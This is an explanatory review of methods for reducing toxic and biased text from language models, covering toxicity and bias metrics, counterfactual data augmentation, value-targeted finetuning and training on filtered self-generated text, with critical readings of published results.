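# Reducing toxic and biased text from language models: balanced finetuning, control prefixes and classifier-guided decoding compared

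## What toxic and biased generation are, and where a model can be corrected

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, by adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) until it predicts each next piece of text well from what comes before. That writing includes insults, slurs and stereotypes, so a trained model can reproduce them. Since the late 2010s, researchers have looked for ways to make models produce less abusive text (detoxification) and write about social groups more evenly (debiasing).

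Most methods for reducing toxic and biased text are one of three types. Finetuning trains the model further on cleaned or balanced text. A control prefix goes before the input and steers the output. Guided decoding leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the probability of each word during generation, usually using a second model that detects toxicity or bias.

### From a context to a word

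All three families act on one short calculation, which the model repeats for every word or piece of a word (a *token*) that it adds. The text so far is the context. From the context and its weights the model computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. Real vocabularies hold tens of thousands of tokens. Here is one of three words, for the context "My boss is an":

| Next word | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Probability after subtracting 2 from the logit of "idiot" |
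|---|---|---|---|---|
| artist | 2.0 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| optimist | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| idiot | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The step from logits to probabilities is

p(word) = exp(logit / T) / (sum of exp(logit / T) over all words)

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model picks. At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65. They add up to 11.76, so "idiot" gets 1.65 / 11.76, or 0.14. A random draw with these probabilities settles the word, the program appends it to the context, and the calculation starts again. About one run in seven will call the boss an idiot.

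A lower temperature favours the most likely words, as the fourth column shows. Another common setting, nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of top words whose probabilities together exceed a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.8, the set contains only "artist" and "optimist", so "idiot" can never appear, but with 0.9 it can. These settings can therefore change measured toxicity and bias without any change to the model. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) found that beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial sentences instead of drawing words at random, got the best scores on several bias measures. It also produced the least varied text, and none of the measures took variety into account.

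### Toxicity shows in one text, bias often only in many

Toxicity means language that is rude or unreasonable and could well drive people out of a conversation. Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's unit Jigsaw, uses roughly this definition and returns a score between 0 and 1 for any short text. Researchers usually call a text toxic if it scores 0.5 or higher. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that the classifier receives only the sentence, without information about the speaker, target or conversation. Researchers in this field have nonetheless usually used it to measure toxicity. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the API's last day.

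Bias is a systematic difference in how generated text treats or represents social groups. It can appear in a model's word probabilities even when each sentence is unobjectionable. No classifier should flag "The nurse said that she was tired", for example. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which mainly studies OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, gives an example in which "The nurse said that" is followed by "she" with probability 22.4% and by "he" with probability 3.1%. About 88% of the continuations that open with one of these pronouns would therefore make the nurse a woman. For comparison, "The man said that" is followed by "he" with probability 31.5% and by "she" with probability 2.4%.

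Vig and colleagues measure bias by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it. For the nurse, this is 3.1 / 22.4, or 0.14, and a model without bias would score 1. Whether 1 is the right target is debatable, since most nurses are women. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, instead compare a model's guesses with United States employment figures, but they don't treat those figures as a goal either. Papers need to give both a measure of bias and the norm behind it, but they do not always state the norm.

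Detecting bias in longer outputs requires sampling many continuations and counting, because a single continuation may not reveal it. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) does this for the base model Apertus-8B, using the prompt "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a". Continuations for women's names heavily favoured "nurse" and "teacher", while "doctor" appeared more often with men's names, by 59 to 41.

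A model as a whole can also be biased while producing little toxic text. In *HALF* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an average toxicity of about 0.001, but it and its smaller version used the most strongly gendered wording of the models tested. This was partly expected, because the prompts included the phrases "American actors" and "American actresses". Bias can also take the form of toxicity. Two small Llama models in the same test were mild on most topics but disproportionately toxic on a few, including Islam.

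### The three points of intervention

The calculation above has two inputs, the weights and the context, and one output, the list of probabilities. Each can be changed.

Finetuning changes the weights. A developer continues training the model on text that seldom calls bosses idiots, which lowers the logit of "idiot" in this context and may lower it in similar ones. A control prefix changes the context. Adding "The following text is polite" at the start makes the same weights produce different logits. Guided decoding corrects the logits after the model computes them. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "idiot" lowers its probability from 0.14 to 0.02, as the last column of the table shows, and raises the probabilities of the other two words. In practice, a classifier or a second language model determines the size of the correction.

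Some methods fit more than one of these categories. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested one that puts a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker before each training document and later puts the non-toxic marker before the prompt, so it changes both the weights and the context. Certain decoding methods act earlier, changing the model's internal state before it produces any logits.

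In 2021, Sheng and colleagues grouped methods differently, by data, training and inference (the moment of use). They put finetuning on balanced data and short prefixes together under data. Both methods depend on someone preparing text, but finetuning retrains the model and its effect stays in the weights, whereas an operator can drop or swap a prefix from one request to the next.

### Measuring toxicity

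To compare models, researchers give them prompts to continue. Gehman and colleagues took theirs from a large collection of web pages linked from Reddit. They split the pages into sentences, removed non-English ones and those shorter than 64 or longer than 1,024 characters, and scored the rest for toxicity with Perspective API. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they drew 25,000 from each quarter of the 0-to-1 scale. They then cut each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt, which averaged about twelve tokens, and scored both halves again. The resulting dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, has 21,744 toxic prompts and 77,272 non-toxic ones.

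A model continues each prompt 25 times. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest score among the 25, averaged over prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or more. For example, suppose there are two prompts with three continuations each, scoring 0.05, 0.10 and 0.62 for the first prompt and 0.02, 0.20 and 0.31 for the second. The highest scores are 0.62 and 0.31, so expected maximum toxicity is 0.465. One of the two prompts has a toxic continuation, so toxicity probability is 50%. Some papers instead report the fraction of all continuations that are toxic, which is one in six here.

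Both of the main metrics measure the worst case, which makes them severe. In the toy vocabulary, "idiot" comes up in 14% of draws, so the chance of at least one in 25 draws is 1 − 0.86^25, or about 98%. After the correction lowers the rate to 2% per draw, the chance over 25 draws is still 42%. A method can therefore remove most toxic outputs and still have a mediocre toxicity probability.

With these tools, Gehman and colleagues found in 2020 that the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries for 48% of non-toxic prompts and 88% of toxic ones. The rates for the much larger GPT-3 were similar, at 50% and 87%. The continuations were at most 20 tokens long, sampled at temperature 1 with a nucleus cutoff of 0.9.

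The 48% is a real finding about uncorrected models, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-2 produced toxic text in ordinary use. Half of the original sentences were toxic as wholes, but fewer than 22,000 of the prompts are, so at least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are the harmless first halves of toxic sentences. Many of the worst ones broke off just after an opening quotation mark or at a phrase like "full of". The replication *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) counted single texts and found that only 4.2% of GPT-2's outputs scored above 0.5 for toxicity. If every prompt carried that risk, 25 tries per prompt would produce at least one toxic text for 66% of prompts. The lower figure of 48% would fit a risk concentrated in certain prompts, though comparing two studies six years apart is rough.

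Toxicity scores also depend on when the text is scored. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) rescored the same prompts with the February 2023 version of the Perspective API, which Jigsaw had retrained since the original scoring. Only 11,676 prompts still counted as toxic, and the scores of GPT-2's old continuations also fell.

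### Measuring fluency

A model that outputs nothing but full stops is perfectly polite, so papers report a measure of fluency next to toxicity. The usual one is *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, where the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means the model gave the text's tokens higher probabilities on average.

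Researchers use perplexity in two ways. They may compute a corrected model's perplexity on ordinary human text, to see whether it still predicts language well, or they may use another model to score the text that the corrected model writes. In the second use, a low value can be misleading. Once a sentence has appeared two or three times in a row, another repetition is easy to predict. If each token gets a probability of 0.9, perplexity is about 1.1, far below that of good prose, even though the text is unreadable. Interesting writing contains words that are hard to predict, which raises its perplexity. Perplexity also depends on the scoring model, and Sheng and colleagues point out that a model trained on little African-American English will score text in that dialect as poor.

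A model's perplexity on held-out text does not indicate how toxic its output is. Gehman and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2 further on very clean documents and another on very toxic ones. Their perplexities on a held-out sample of web text were nearly the same, at 18.57 and 18.53 respectively.

### Chat models in 2025 and 2026

Most people now use chat or "instruct" models, which are base models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. With harmless input, they are much less toxic than base models. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) compared the base and instruct versions of two open models on non-toxic prompts. Toxicity fell from 20.3% in the base version to 2.6% in the instruct version for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and from 21.7% to 4.7% for Mistral 7B. With toxic prompts, the instruct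 versions still reached 63% and 79%. The drop from base to instruct model is informative, but the percentages should not be compared with the 48% for GPT-2, because the paper defines them loosely, at one point as an average score.

Measured toxicity depends heavily on the set-up. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) also used toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, but they asked the models to complete the text and counted single replies with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was 3.2%, compared with 63% in the other study. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a rate of 7%.

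Later training can undo the gain. The "Thinking" version of the same Qwen model, which writes out reasoning before it answers, gave toxic replies in 33% of cases, even though Kini and colleagues scored only the final answers. But a 7B reasoning model from DeepSeek gave toxic replies in 8% of cases, compared with 28% for its instruct baseline, so reasoning models are not always more toxic.

Chat models also refuse requests for abusive text more reliably than they avoid continuing it. In a small test in *TriEval* (2026), four chat models, including Llama 3 8B and Claude Haiku, declined every explicit request for harmful text. Yet *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports toxic output in 34–40% of cases when Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 instruct models were given prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups.

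There is less public evidence about the largest commercial models. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless replies to harmful requests and did about as well on bias as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. This is the developer's own summary, and it covers something different from what the benchmark measures. Kini and colleagues reviewed the documentation for models such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found safety tests but no toxicity results.

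Stereotypes have been harder to remove than insults. Across 22 models, *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found "she" over-represented for typically female jobs and "he" for typically male ones almost everywhere. Gadhia and colleagues had versions of one open model, OLMo 3 7B, from successive stages of training write stories about workers of unstated gender. Every stage raised the odds of a female character, in the end to 3.14 times those of the base model (enough to turn an even chance into 76%). But secretaries and nurses remained the most likely to be women, and carpenters and mechanics the least likely, a pattern that a single overall count of "he" and "she" would have missed. Models can fall back on stereotypes even when the prompt indicates a character's gender. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), a model had to continue a story that began with "the nurse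 and his partner", and in some versions it introduced a new man as the hero and made the nurse a woman he had met.

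## Finetuning on data balanced between social groups

A model writes "she" after "The nurse said that" because its training text used "she" in such sentences far more often than "he". One remedy is to finetune the model on text in which each group appears equally often in the same contexts. The usual way to make such text is *counterfactual data augmentation*, in which a program copies the training sentences, swaps the words for one group with words for another in the copies, and adds the copies to the original text. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for gender, and most people who use it still apply it to gender.

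### One sentence, step by step

The program needs a list of word pairs. Lu and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, with pairs such as "he" and "she", "king" and "queen", and "actor" and "actress". Given the sentence "The nurse said that she had lost her keys", the program makes a copy and replaces each listed word with its partner, producing "The nurse said that he had lost his keys." The word "nurse" is not on the list, so it stays the same, and the job now appears once with each gender.

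Both sentences go into the training data. The developer then continues training with the ordinary next-token loss. Nothing in the loss refers to gender.

The program also swaps gendered words without checking whether the text fits a stereotype. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) gives the example of a mother of two who works as a software engineer and becomes a father with the same job in the copy. The original goes against the stereotype and the copy fits it. This is fine, because the totals balance only if the swaps run in both directions.

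To see why even totals should help, suppose the text contains "The nurse said that" 100 times, with "she" as the next word 90 times and "he" 10 times. Augmentation adds 100 mirrored copies, so each pronoun now comes next 100 times. In general, a word that appears n₁ times with male terms and n₂ times with female terms appears n₁ + n₂ times with each after augmentation. If the model gives "she" probability q and "he" probability 1 − q, its average loss at that position is

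loss = −(share of "she" × ln q + share of "he" × ln(1 − q))

which is lowest when q equals the share of "she". A model that enters finetuning with q = 0.9 has a loss of 1.20 on the balanced text and can bring it down to 0.69 by moving to q = 0.5, so training pushes it that way. On the original text it is the other way round: q = 0.9 gives a loss of 0.33 and q = 0.5 gives 0.69. A perfectly balanced model must therefore predict ordinary text slightly worse, though only at the few positions where gender matters. The method also has a norm built in. Its target is one half for every occupation, whatever the employment figures are.

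Lu and colleagues tested this on a small recurrent network, an older type of language model, which they trained from scratch on 36,718 sentences from Wikipedia. About 7,600 of these contained a gendered word. They compared the log-probability of job titles after openings such as "He is a" and "She is a". Without augmentation, the average gap was 0.054, so a typical job title was about 5.5% more likely after one pronoun than after the other. Swapping every listed word reduced the gap by 85% and raised perplexity only from 83.4 to 83.6. Without augmentation, the bias grew during training as the loss fell, as one would expect if the bias helps to predict the text.

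This test is about as favourable to the method as possible, because the model had no earlier associations to overwrite and the test sentences differ by the same kind of swap that produced the training data.

### Where swapping breaks

The pronoun "her" has two male counterparts. In "her teacher was proud of her", the first "her" should become "his" and the second "him". A dictionary of word pairs cannot distinguish the two uses, so Lu and colleagues used part-of-speech tags, which label each word's grammatical role. Their list also contains odd pairs, such as "governor" with "matron" and "manager" with "manageress". For a sentence about a governor signing a bill, their method adds a copy in which a matron signs it.

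Swapping gendered words to balance the data can make a sentence false, because some facts depend on sex. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) cites a sentence about a woman who has hot flashes because of menopause, which a naive swap turns into a sentence about a man. A grammar check won't catch this error because the new sentence is grammatical.

Swapping "queen" in a passage about Queen Elizabeth produces nonsense, so Lu and colleagues left gendered words alone when they referred to a named person. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *It's All in the Name* that this can strengthen the bias. If a text calls Tom a powerful executive and refers to him as "he", the copy keeps the "he", and the combined data links "he" with "executive" twice as often as before. This may be why the grammar-aware version of the method cut bias by only 46% in Lu and colleagues' language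 model, compared with 85% for the crude version.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues addressed this by swapping names too. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from United States Social Security records and matched each male name with a female name that was about as strongly gendered and about as common. If "John" were paired with "Taylor", a name that both men and women have, the swap would sometimes turn a male Taylor into John and leave the gender unchanged. If a very common male name were paired with a rare female one, the rare name would appear mostly in male contexts after the swap and become a new marker for them. They used software that recognises names to avoid swapping "amber" when it means the colour or "rose" when it means the flower.

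Swapping gendered words is easier in English than in languages with grammatical gender, where a program has to find and change every word that agrees with the person. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) treats a robust scheme for this as beyond its scope, and instead swaps the words in the English sentences and uses a model to translate them. Another method uses grammatical analysis to make the swaps in such languages, but according to *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023), it can still produce ungrammatical English and does not handle names.

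Many identities have no word pairs. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) extended the method to race and religion with sets of three words, such as "black, white, asian" and "church, synagogue, mosque". Swapping word by word also changes words that don't refer to race, so "black coffee" can become "asian coffee". The religious sets cover Jews, Christians and Muslims, but leave out Hindus, Buddhists and atheists. The gender list has no entry for people who are neither men nor women. A list for disability seems hard to write, since most sentences about people without a disability don't mention disability. Research has mostly focused on identities that have word pairs. In their survey *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (2023), Gupta, Venkit and colleagues counted 114 papers on gender bias, 11 on disability and 9 on age.

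### Replacing sentences instead of adding them

Augmentation can double the amount of text, which lengthens training. Hall Maudslay and colleagues noted that it also gives the text strange statistics, since almost every word count is even and no word occurs exactly once. They proposed *counterfactual data substitution*, which either swaps a whole document or leaves it as it is, with equal probability. This keeps the expected counts balanced, the corpus the same size, and pronouns consistent within each document.

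They tested these variants on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent word meanings), not on a model that writes text. One test measures how differently male and female terms associate with maths and the arts, where 0 means no difference. With embeddings from news text, the effect was 1.32 before any correction and 0.67 after plain augmentation. Adding the names brought it to −0.49, a slight tilt the other way. With embeddings from Wikipedia, the effect fell less, from 1.64 to 1.58 with plain augmentation and to 1.06 with names.

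### Why associations can survive

A second test in the same study shows that a word list can miss bias carried by words outside it. The test covers careers and family, and marks gender by first names instead of pronouns. On news text, plain augmentation did not reduce the effect (1.74 before, 1.79 after), because the names were not on the list. Substitution with paired names reduced it to 1.45, which is still large.

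Words can also be associated indirectly. "Football" and "business" may end up close together because both often occur near male words, and they can stay close even after the pronouns are balanced. Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that plain augmentation did not break up such clusters. Swapping names as well made the clusters 49% less pure on average, so about half of the pattern remained. These embeddings, too, were trained from scratch.

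A pretrained language model has also already learned its associations from a much larger body of text. Meade and colleagues finetuned on a tenth of English Wikipedia for 2,000 steps of 512 sequences each, or about a million sequences. The loss directly corrects the model only in contexts that occur in those sequences, and the correction may not generalise to others. Training may also change the model's output more than its internal representations. Gupta and colleagues describe a 2021 study that trained classifiers to detect bias in models' internal states and found that debiasing a model against a particular bias can leave that bias more strongly encoded in those states.

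### Stereotype benchmarks and what augmentation did to them

Meade and colleagues ran the main comparison of debiasing methods from this period. They relied largely on two benchmarks that later papers also use.

StereoSet gives a model a sentence with a gap, such as "our housekeeper is ___", and three ways to fill it: a stereotypical word ("Mexican"), an anti-stereotypical one ("American") and a meaningless one ("computer"). The *stereotype score* is the percentage of examples in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical word than to the anti-stereotypical one, ideally 50. The *language modelling score* is the percentage in which it assigns a higher probability to a meaningful word than to the meaningless one, ideally 100. CrowS-Pairs has pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, for example one that calls people in trailers alcoholics and one that says the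 same of people in mansions. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which the model rates the stereotypical sentence as more likely, ideally 50.

The survey covered GPT-2 and three models that fill gaps in text instead of continuing it: BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. After finetuning on gender-swapped Wikipedia text, the scores for gender changed as follows:

| Model | Stereotype score (StereoSet) | Language modelling score (StereoSet) | CrowS-Pairs score |
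|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.3 → 59.6 | 84.2 → 83.1 | 57.3 → 56.1 |
| ALBERT | 59.9 → 55.9 | 89.8 → 77.1 | 48.1 → 49.2 |
| RoBERTa | 66.3 → 64.4 | 88.9 → 88.8 | 60.2 → 56.3 |
| GPT-2 | 62.7 → 64.0 | 91.0 → 90.4 | 56.9 → 56.9 |

GPT-2, the only one of the four models built to generate text, became slightly more stereotyped on StereoSet after finetuning. Three runs with different random seeds averaged 64.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the increase was not due to a single unlucky run. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 30.2 to 35.3. Balancing some pronouns should have a much smaller effect, so most of this rise probably came from the extra training itself.

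ALBERT has the largest improvement in the table, but also the largest fall in language modelling performance. Meade and colleagues explain that this is suspicious because a model that chooses at random gets a perfect stereotype score of 50, so a model can look less biased simply by getting worse at language.

A rough calculation suggests that this happened to ALBERT. Its language modelling score fell from 89.8 to an average of 78.3 over three runs. Choosing at random gives a score of 50 on this measure too, so the score would fall by the same amount if the model began choosing at random on 29% of the examples and stayed the same on the rest. That change would also lower its stereotype score from 59.9 to 57.1, close to the actual average of 56.9.

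The survey includes dropout as a rival method, but it also serves as a check on whether the swapped words themselves reduce bias. Dropout also trains the model further on Wikipedia, but without swapping any words. It randomly switches off more of the network during training, which is meant to make the model rely less on associations between particular words. On ALBERT it did almost exactly as well as augmentation, with an average stereotype score of 57.4 and a language modelling score of 77.5. It also came close on the religion examples in CrowS-Pairs, where augmentation appeared to help GPT-2 greatly, lowering its score from 62.9 to 51.4, and dropout lowered it to 52.4. That part of the benchmark has only 105 pairs, so augmentation's improvement amounts to a dozen of them, and neither method helped GPT-2 on StereoSet's religion examples. RoBERTa provides the best evidence that swapping words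 helps. Augmentation improved its gender scores on both benchmarks with hardly any loss in language modelling, and dropout improved them much less.

Augmentation did not hurt the models' ability to learn other tasks. After further training on a standard set of language-understanding tests, BERT's average fell by 0.2 points and GPT-2's rose by 1.2. Meade and colleagues found Self-Debias, which works during decoding and changes no weights, the most reliable of the five methods they compared. They also warn that a score far from 50 on either benchmark shows bias, but a score of 50 does not rule it out. Both benchmarks reflect stereotypes that North American crowdworkers came up with.

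### Very small datasets

People can choose or write every example in a small set, which avoids many of the failures of a word list. This is a reason to try ten examples even though a million swapped sequences achieve so little.

In *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023) found the sentences in which BERT was most confident about gender. They replaced the gendered words with balanced phrases, such as "he or she" for "he" and "either girl or boy" for "boy", then finetuned on 10, 50 or 100 of the edited sentences. They report that ten examples are enough to reduce bias significantly with minimal loss in language modelling.

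Their results are less encouraging. With ten examples from Wikipedia, BERT's stereotype score went from 60.3 to 59.4, and its CrowS-Pairs score from 57.3 to 54.6. An appendix gives the standard deviation between runs as 0.7 points for the stereotype score and about 3 for CrowS-Pairs, so both changes are about as large as the variation between runs. The main results give a language modelling score of 80.3, down from 84.2, while the appendix gives 84.6 for what looks like the same experiment. With 100 examples, the stereotype score fell further, to 58.0, and the language modelling score fell to 78.7, the same pattern as with ALBERT.

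In one variant, Thakur and colleagues replaced every gendered word with "person". After finetuning on 100 such examples, BERT scored 50.6 on CrowS-Pairs, close to the ideal of 50, and its perplexity was 1.0, the lowest possible value. A model that had learned to put "person" in every gap would get the same results. The researchers advise against applying their blunt replacements to a whole dataset and note that the method mishandles sentences such as "She needs to see a gynecologist".

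For *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison at OpenAI had people write the examples. They chose eight sensitive topics, among them injustice, health and relationships, and wrote down the position a model should take on each. They then prepared 80 questions, which a professional writer answered in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy questions covered general subjects, and only ten covered topics on which the model had done badly. The answer to "What makes a person beautiful?", for instance, explains that standards differ between people and cultures. According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the whole set came to about 120 kilobytes, or about one five-millionth of the 570 gigabytes of training data for GPT-3.

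They finetuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and compared them with the originals and with control models finetuned on ordinary well-written passages. Each model answered 40 new questions three times, and three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position. For the largest model, the average rating rose from 3.20 to 4.56 on health and from 2.86 to 3.93 on abuse and violence, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Toxicity scores from Perspective API also fell. The control models' results were in between, so finetuning on well-written text accounts for part of the effect. The gains grew with model size. On 18 tests of skills such as arithmetic and trivia, the largest model mostly stayed within one percentage point of the original, and its largest drop was 2.1 points in six-digit addition.

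These results are much better than any from swapping, but they measure something different, namely how well answers to questions match positions that the researchers chose from an American point of view. Stereotypes in free text were harder to remove. Solaiman and Dennison also had the models complete openings such as "Muslims are" hundreds of times and noted the most characteristic word. In the largest model, the word for Muslims changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual", while in the smallest finetuned model it was "Terrorism". The top words for women and men in the largest model went from "Mom" and "Hero" to "Lady" and "Computer". One word per group is a crude measure, but it suggests that the 80 answers taught the model how to answer questions more than they changed what it associates with each group.

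Who writes the examples also matters. Solaiman and Dennison first used answers written by one of the researchers instead of a professional writer, which produced weaker and, as far as they noticed, more biased output. Gupta and colleagues cite 2023 work by Felkner and colleagues in which text written by members of a marginalised community reduced a model's bias against that community. Using such text may be the more promising approach for groups without convenient word pairs.

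### Side effects on truthfulness, toxicity and other biases

Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Paying Alignment Tax with Contrastive Learning*, repeated the augmentation experiment with somewhat newer models, the latest from 2023, and examined what else changed. They finetuned GPT-2, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's Llama 2 7B separately on text with swapped gender, race or religion terms, producing nine models.

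A judge model scored how truthful the models' answers were on a test of common misconceptions. Llama 2 scored 80.4 before finetuning, 75.5 after the gender swaps, 43.9 after the religion swaps and 39.5 after the race swaps. Phi-2 lost between 5 and 10 points. GPT-2 gained 15 points from the gender swaps and changed little with the others. Llama 2's answers may not have become as false as the judge's scores suggest, because after the race and religion swaps they shared more words with the reference answers than before. In multiple-choice tests of knowledge, Phi-2 fell from 44.0% to 38.9% in psychology after the gender swaps, while Llama 2 changed by no more than three points in any non-technical subject.

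Balanced finetuning did not make the models less toxic. Korkmaz and colleagues report reduced toxicity, but in their results table the average RealToxicityPrompts score rose for six of the nine finetuned models and fell for two. All the averages were below 0.01, so the differences were tiny. There is no strong reason to expect balancing to reduce toxicity, because swapping the social group named in an insult does not remove the insult.

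Most experiments are not designed to test whether correcting one kind of bias changes others. Meade and colleagues tested each balanced model only on StereoSet examples of the bias it was meant to correct, such as gender or race, so they would have missed a shift in another kind. Solaiman and Dennison did report what they consider new biases after finetuning. One mid-sized model's top word for Jews was "Intelligence", and another's for women was "Tomboy". Gupta and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that methods made for one kind of bias often do not work for others.

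## Finetuning on low-toxicity text and on human preferences

Finetuning on balanced text does little to reduce toxicity. To reduce insults, a developer can instead finetune the model on text that contains hardly any, which is called *domain-adaptive training*, or on pairs of texts, with one example of what to write and one of what to avoid.

### Training on the cleanest part of a corpus

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues scored web documents with Perspective API, kept the least toxic 2% (about 150,000) and continued training GPT-2 on them with the ordinary next-token loss. Wang, Ping and colleagues repeated this with a 1.3-billion-parameter Nvidia model in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (2022). Toxicity probability fell from 59% to 43%. Perplexity rose only from 10.18 to 10.40, and average accuracy on nine language tasks did not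 fall.

The training text has to be less toxic than what the model already writes. Wang and colleagues also finetuned on online comments that human annotators had marked as non-toxic, and toxicity probability rose to 61%. Those comments had an average toxicity score of 0.17, compared with 0.12 for documents that the model wrote without a prompt and 0.01 for the filtered web documents.

Finetuning on low-toxicity text lowers the probability of words that don't appear in that text, but mostly in contexts that resemble it. The middle of a rant doesn't resemble it, so the model's behavior there stays largely the same. Toxicity probability fell from 51% to 33% with non-toxic prompts, but only from 90% to 79% with toxic prompts.

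### Text that the model writes itself

Wang and colleagues got better results by having the model write its own training text. Their best version has four steps:

1. **Build prompts.** The model writes 100,000 documents from nothing. The developers score them with Perspective API, take the cleanest 25,000 and cut each in half. The first halves become the prompts.
2. **Generate.** The model continues each prompt four times, for up to 1,000 tokens, which gives 100,000 new documents.
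3. **Filter.** The developers score these too and keep the cleaner half.
4. **Finetune.** They train the model on the remaining 50,000 documents three times over, with the ordinary loss.

This lowered the toxicity probability of the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 37%, compared with 43% for web documents, and used a third as many documents. Most of the gain does not depend on the prompts. When the developers skipped the first step and filtered text that the model had written without a prompt, the toxicity probability was 38%.

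Handwritten prompts did worse. One that described the text as kind and respectful led to a toxicity probability of 43%. With another, which said the text would not be rude or disrespectful, the model generated more toxic documents than it did without a prompt, and finetuning on the cleaner half of them raised toxicity probability to 62%. When Wang and colleagues generated all the documents from the single cleanest prompt, the average toxicity of the data was close to zero, but the finetuned model still had a toxicity probability of 52%. They attribute this to a lack of variety.

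A model's own text works with less data because it corrects the model in the contexts it will meet in use. Ordinary training teaches a model to predict the next word of human text, but in use it continues its own words and may end up in contexts that human text rarely contains. As evidence, Wang and colleagues report that the model's perplexity was 5.98 on the generated text and 7.93 on the web text, so the generated text was closer to what it tends to write. They also found that finetuning a model of 126 million parameters on its own text lowered expected maximum toxicity from 0.56 to 0.39, while text from the larger and more fluent model lowered it to 0.41.

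Neither is strong evidence, because the second difference is small and the perplexity comparison partly reflects the sampling method. Wang and colleagues generated the text with nucleus sampling, which leaves out unlikely words, so we would expect low perplexity. A model trained on such text may also learn to avoid unlikely words in general, some of which are toxic. Finetuning the model on its own unfiltered text would show how much this contributes, but they did not include such a version in their comparison.

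Perplexity rose from 10.18 to 11.19, a larger loss in fluency than with web documents. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of this increase is harmless, because the test text includes toxic documents to which a detoxified model should assign lower probability. Their figures give this little support, since perplexity rose by almost the same proportion on the cleanest 5% of the test text (9.7%, from 9.07 to 9.95) as on the full set (9.9%).

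Wang and colleagues used Perspective API both to select the training text and to score the results, which could exaggerate the benefit. They therefore asked people to rate the most toxic continuation for each of 300 prompts. Average human ratings fell from 0.44 to 0.36 after training on the model's own text, and to 0.38 after training on web documents. The improvement is real, but smaller than the fall in Perspective API's scores from 0.57 to 0.43, and people rated the continuations similarly whichever kind of text was used for training.

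### Larger models

Wang and colleagues tested five models trained on the same corpus. The largest had 530 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3.

| Parameters | Toxicity probability before | After web documents | After own text | Perplexity before | Perplexity after own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% | 37% | 30% | 17.76 | 19.55 |
| 357 million | 58% | 43% | 36% | 13.18 | 14.39 |
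| 1.3 billion | 59% | 43% | 37% | 10.18 | 11.19 |
| 8.3 billion | 59% | 45% | 38% | 7.86 | 8.91 |
| 530 billion | 59% | 49% | 43% | 6.27 | 7.86 |

Before finetuning, the larger models were much better at predicting text but about as toxic as the smaller ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that toxicity comes from the training data.

They also conclude that larger models are harder to detoxify, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Training on the model's own text lowered toxicity probability by 27 points in the smallest model and 16 in the largest, but by 21 or 22 points in all three models between them, even though those three span a factor of 23 in size. The largest model also trained with half the learning rate of the others, so each update changed its weights less, which could account for some of the smaller reduction.

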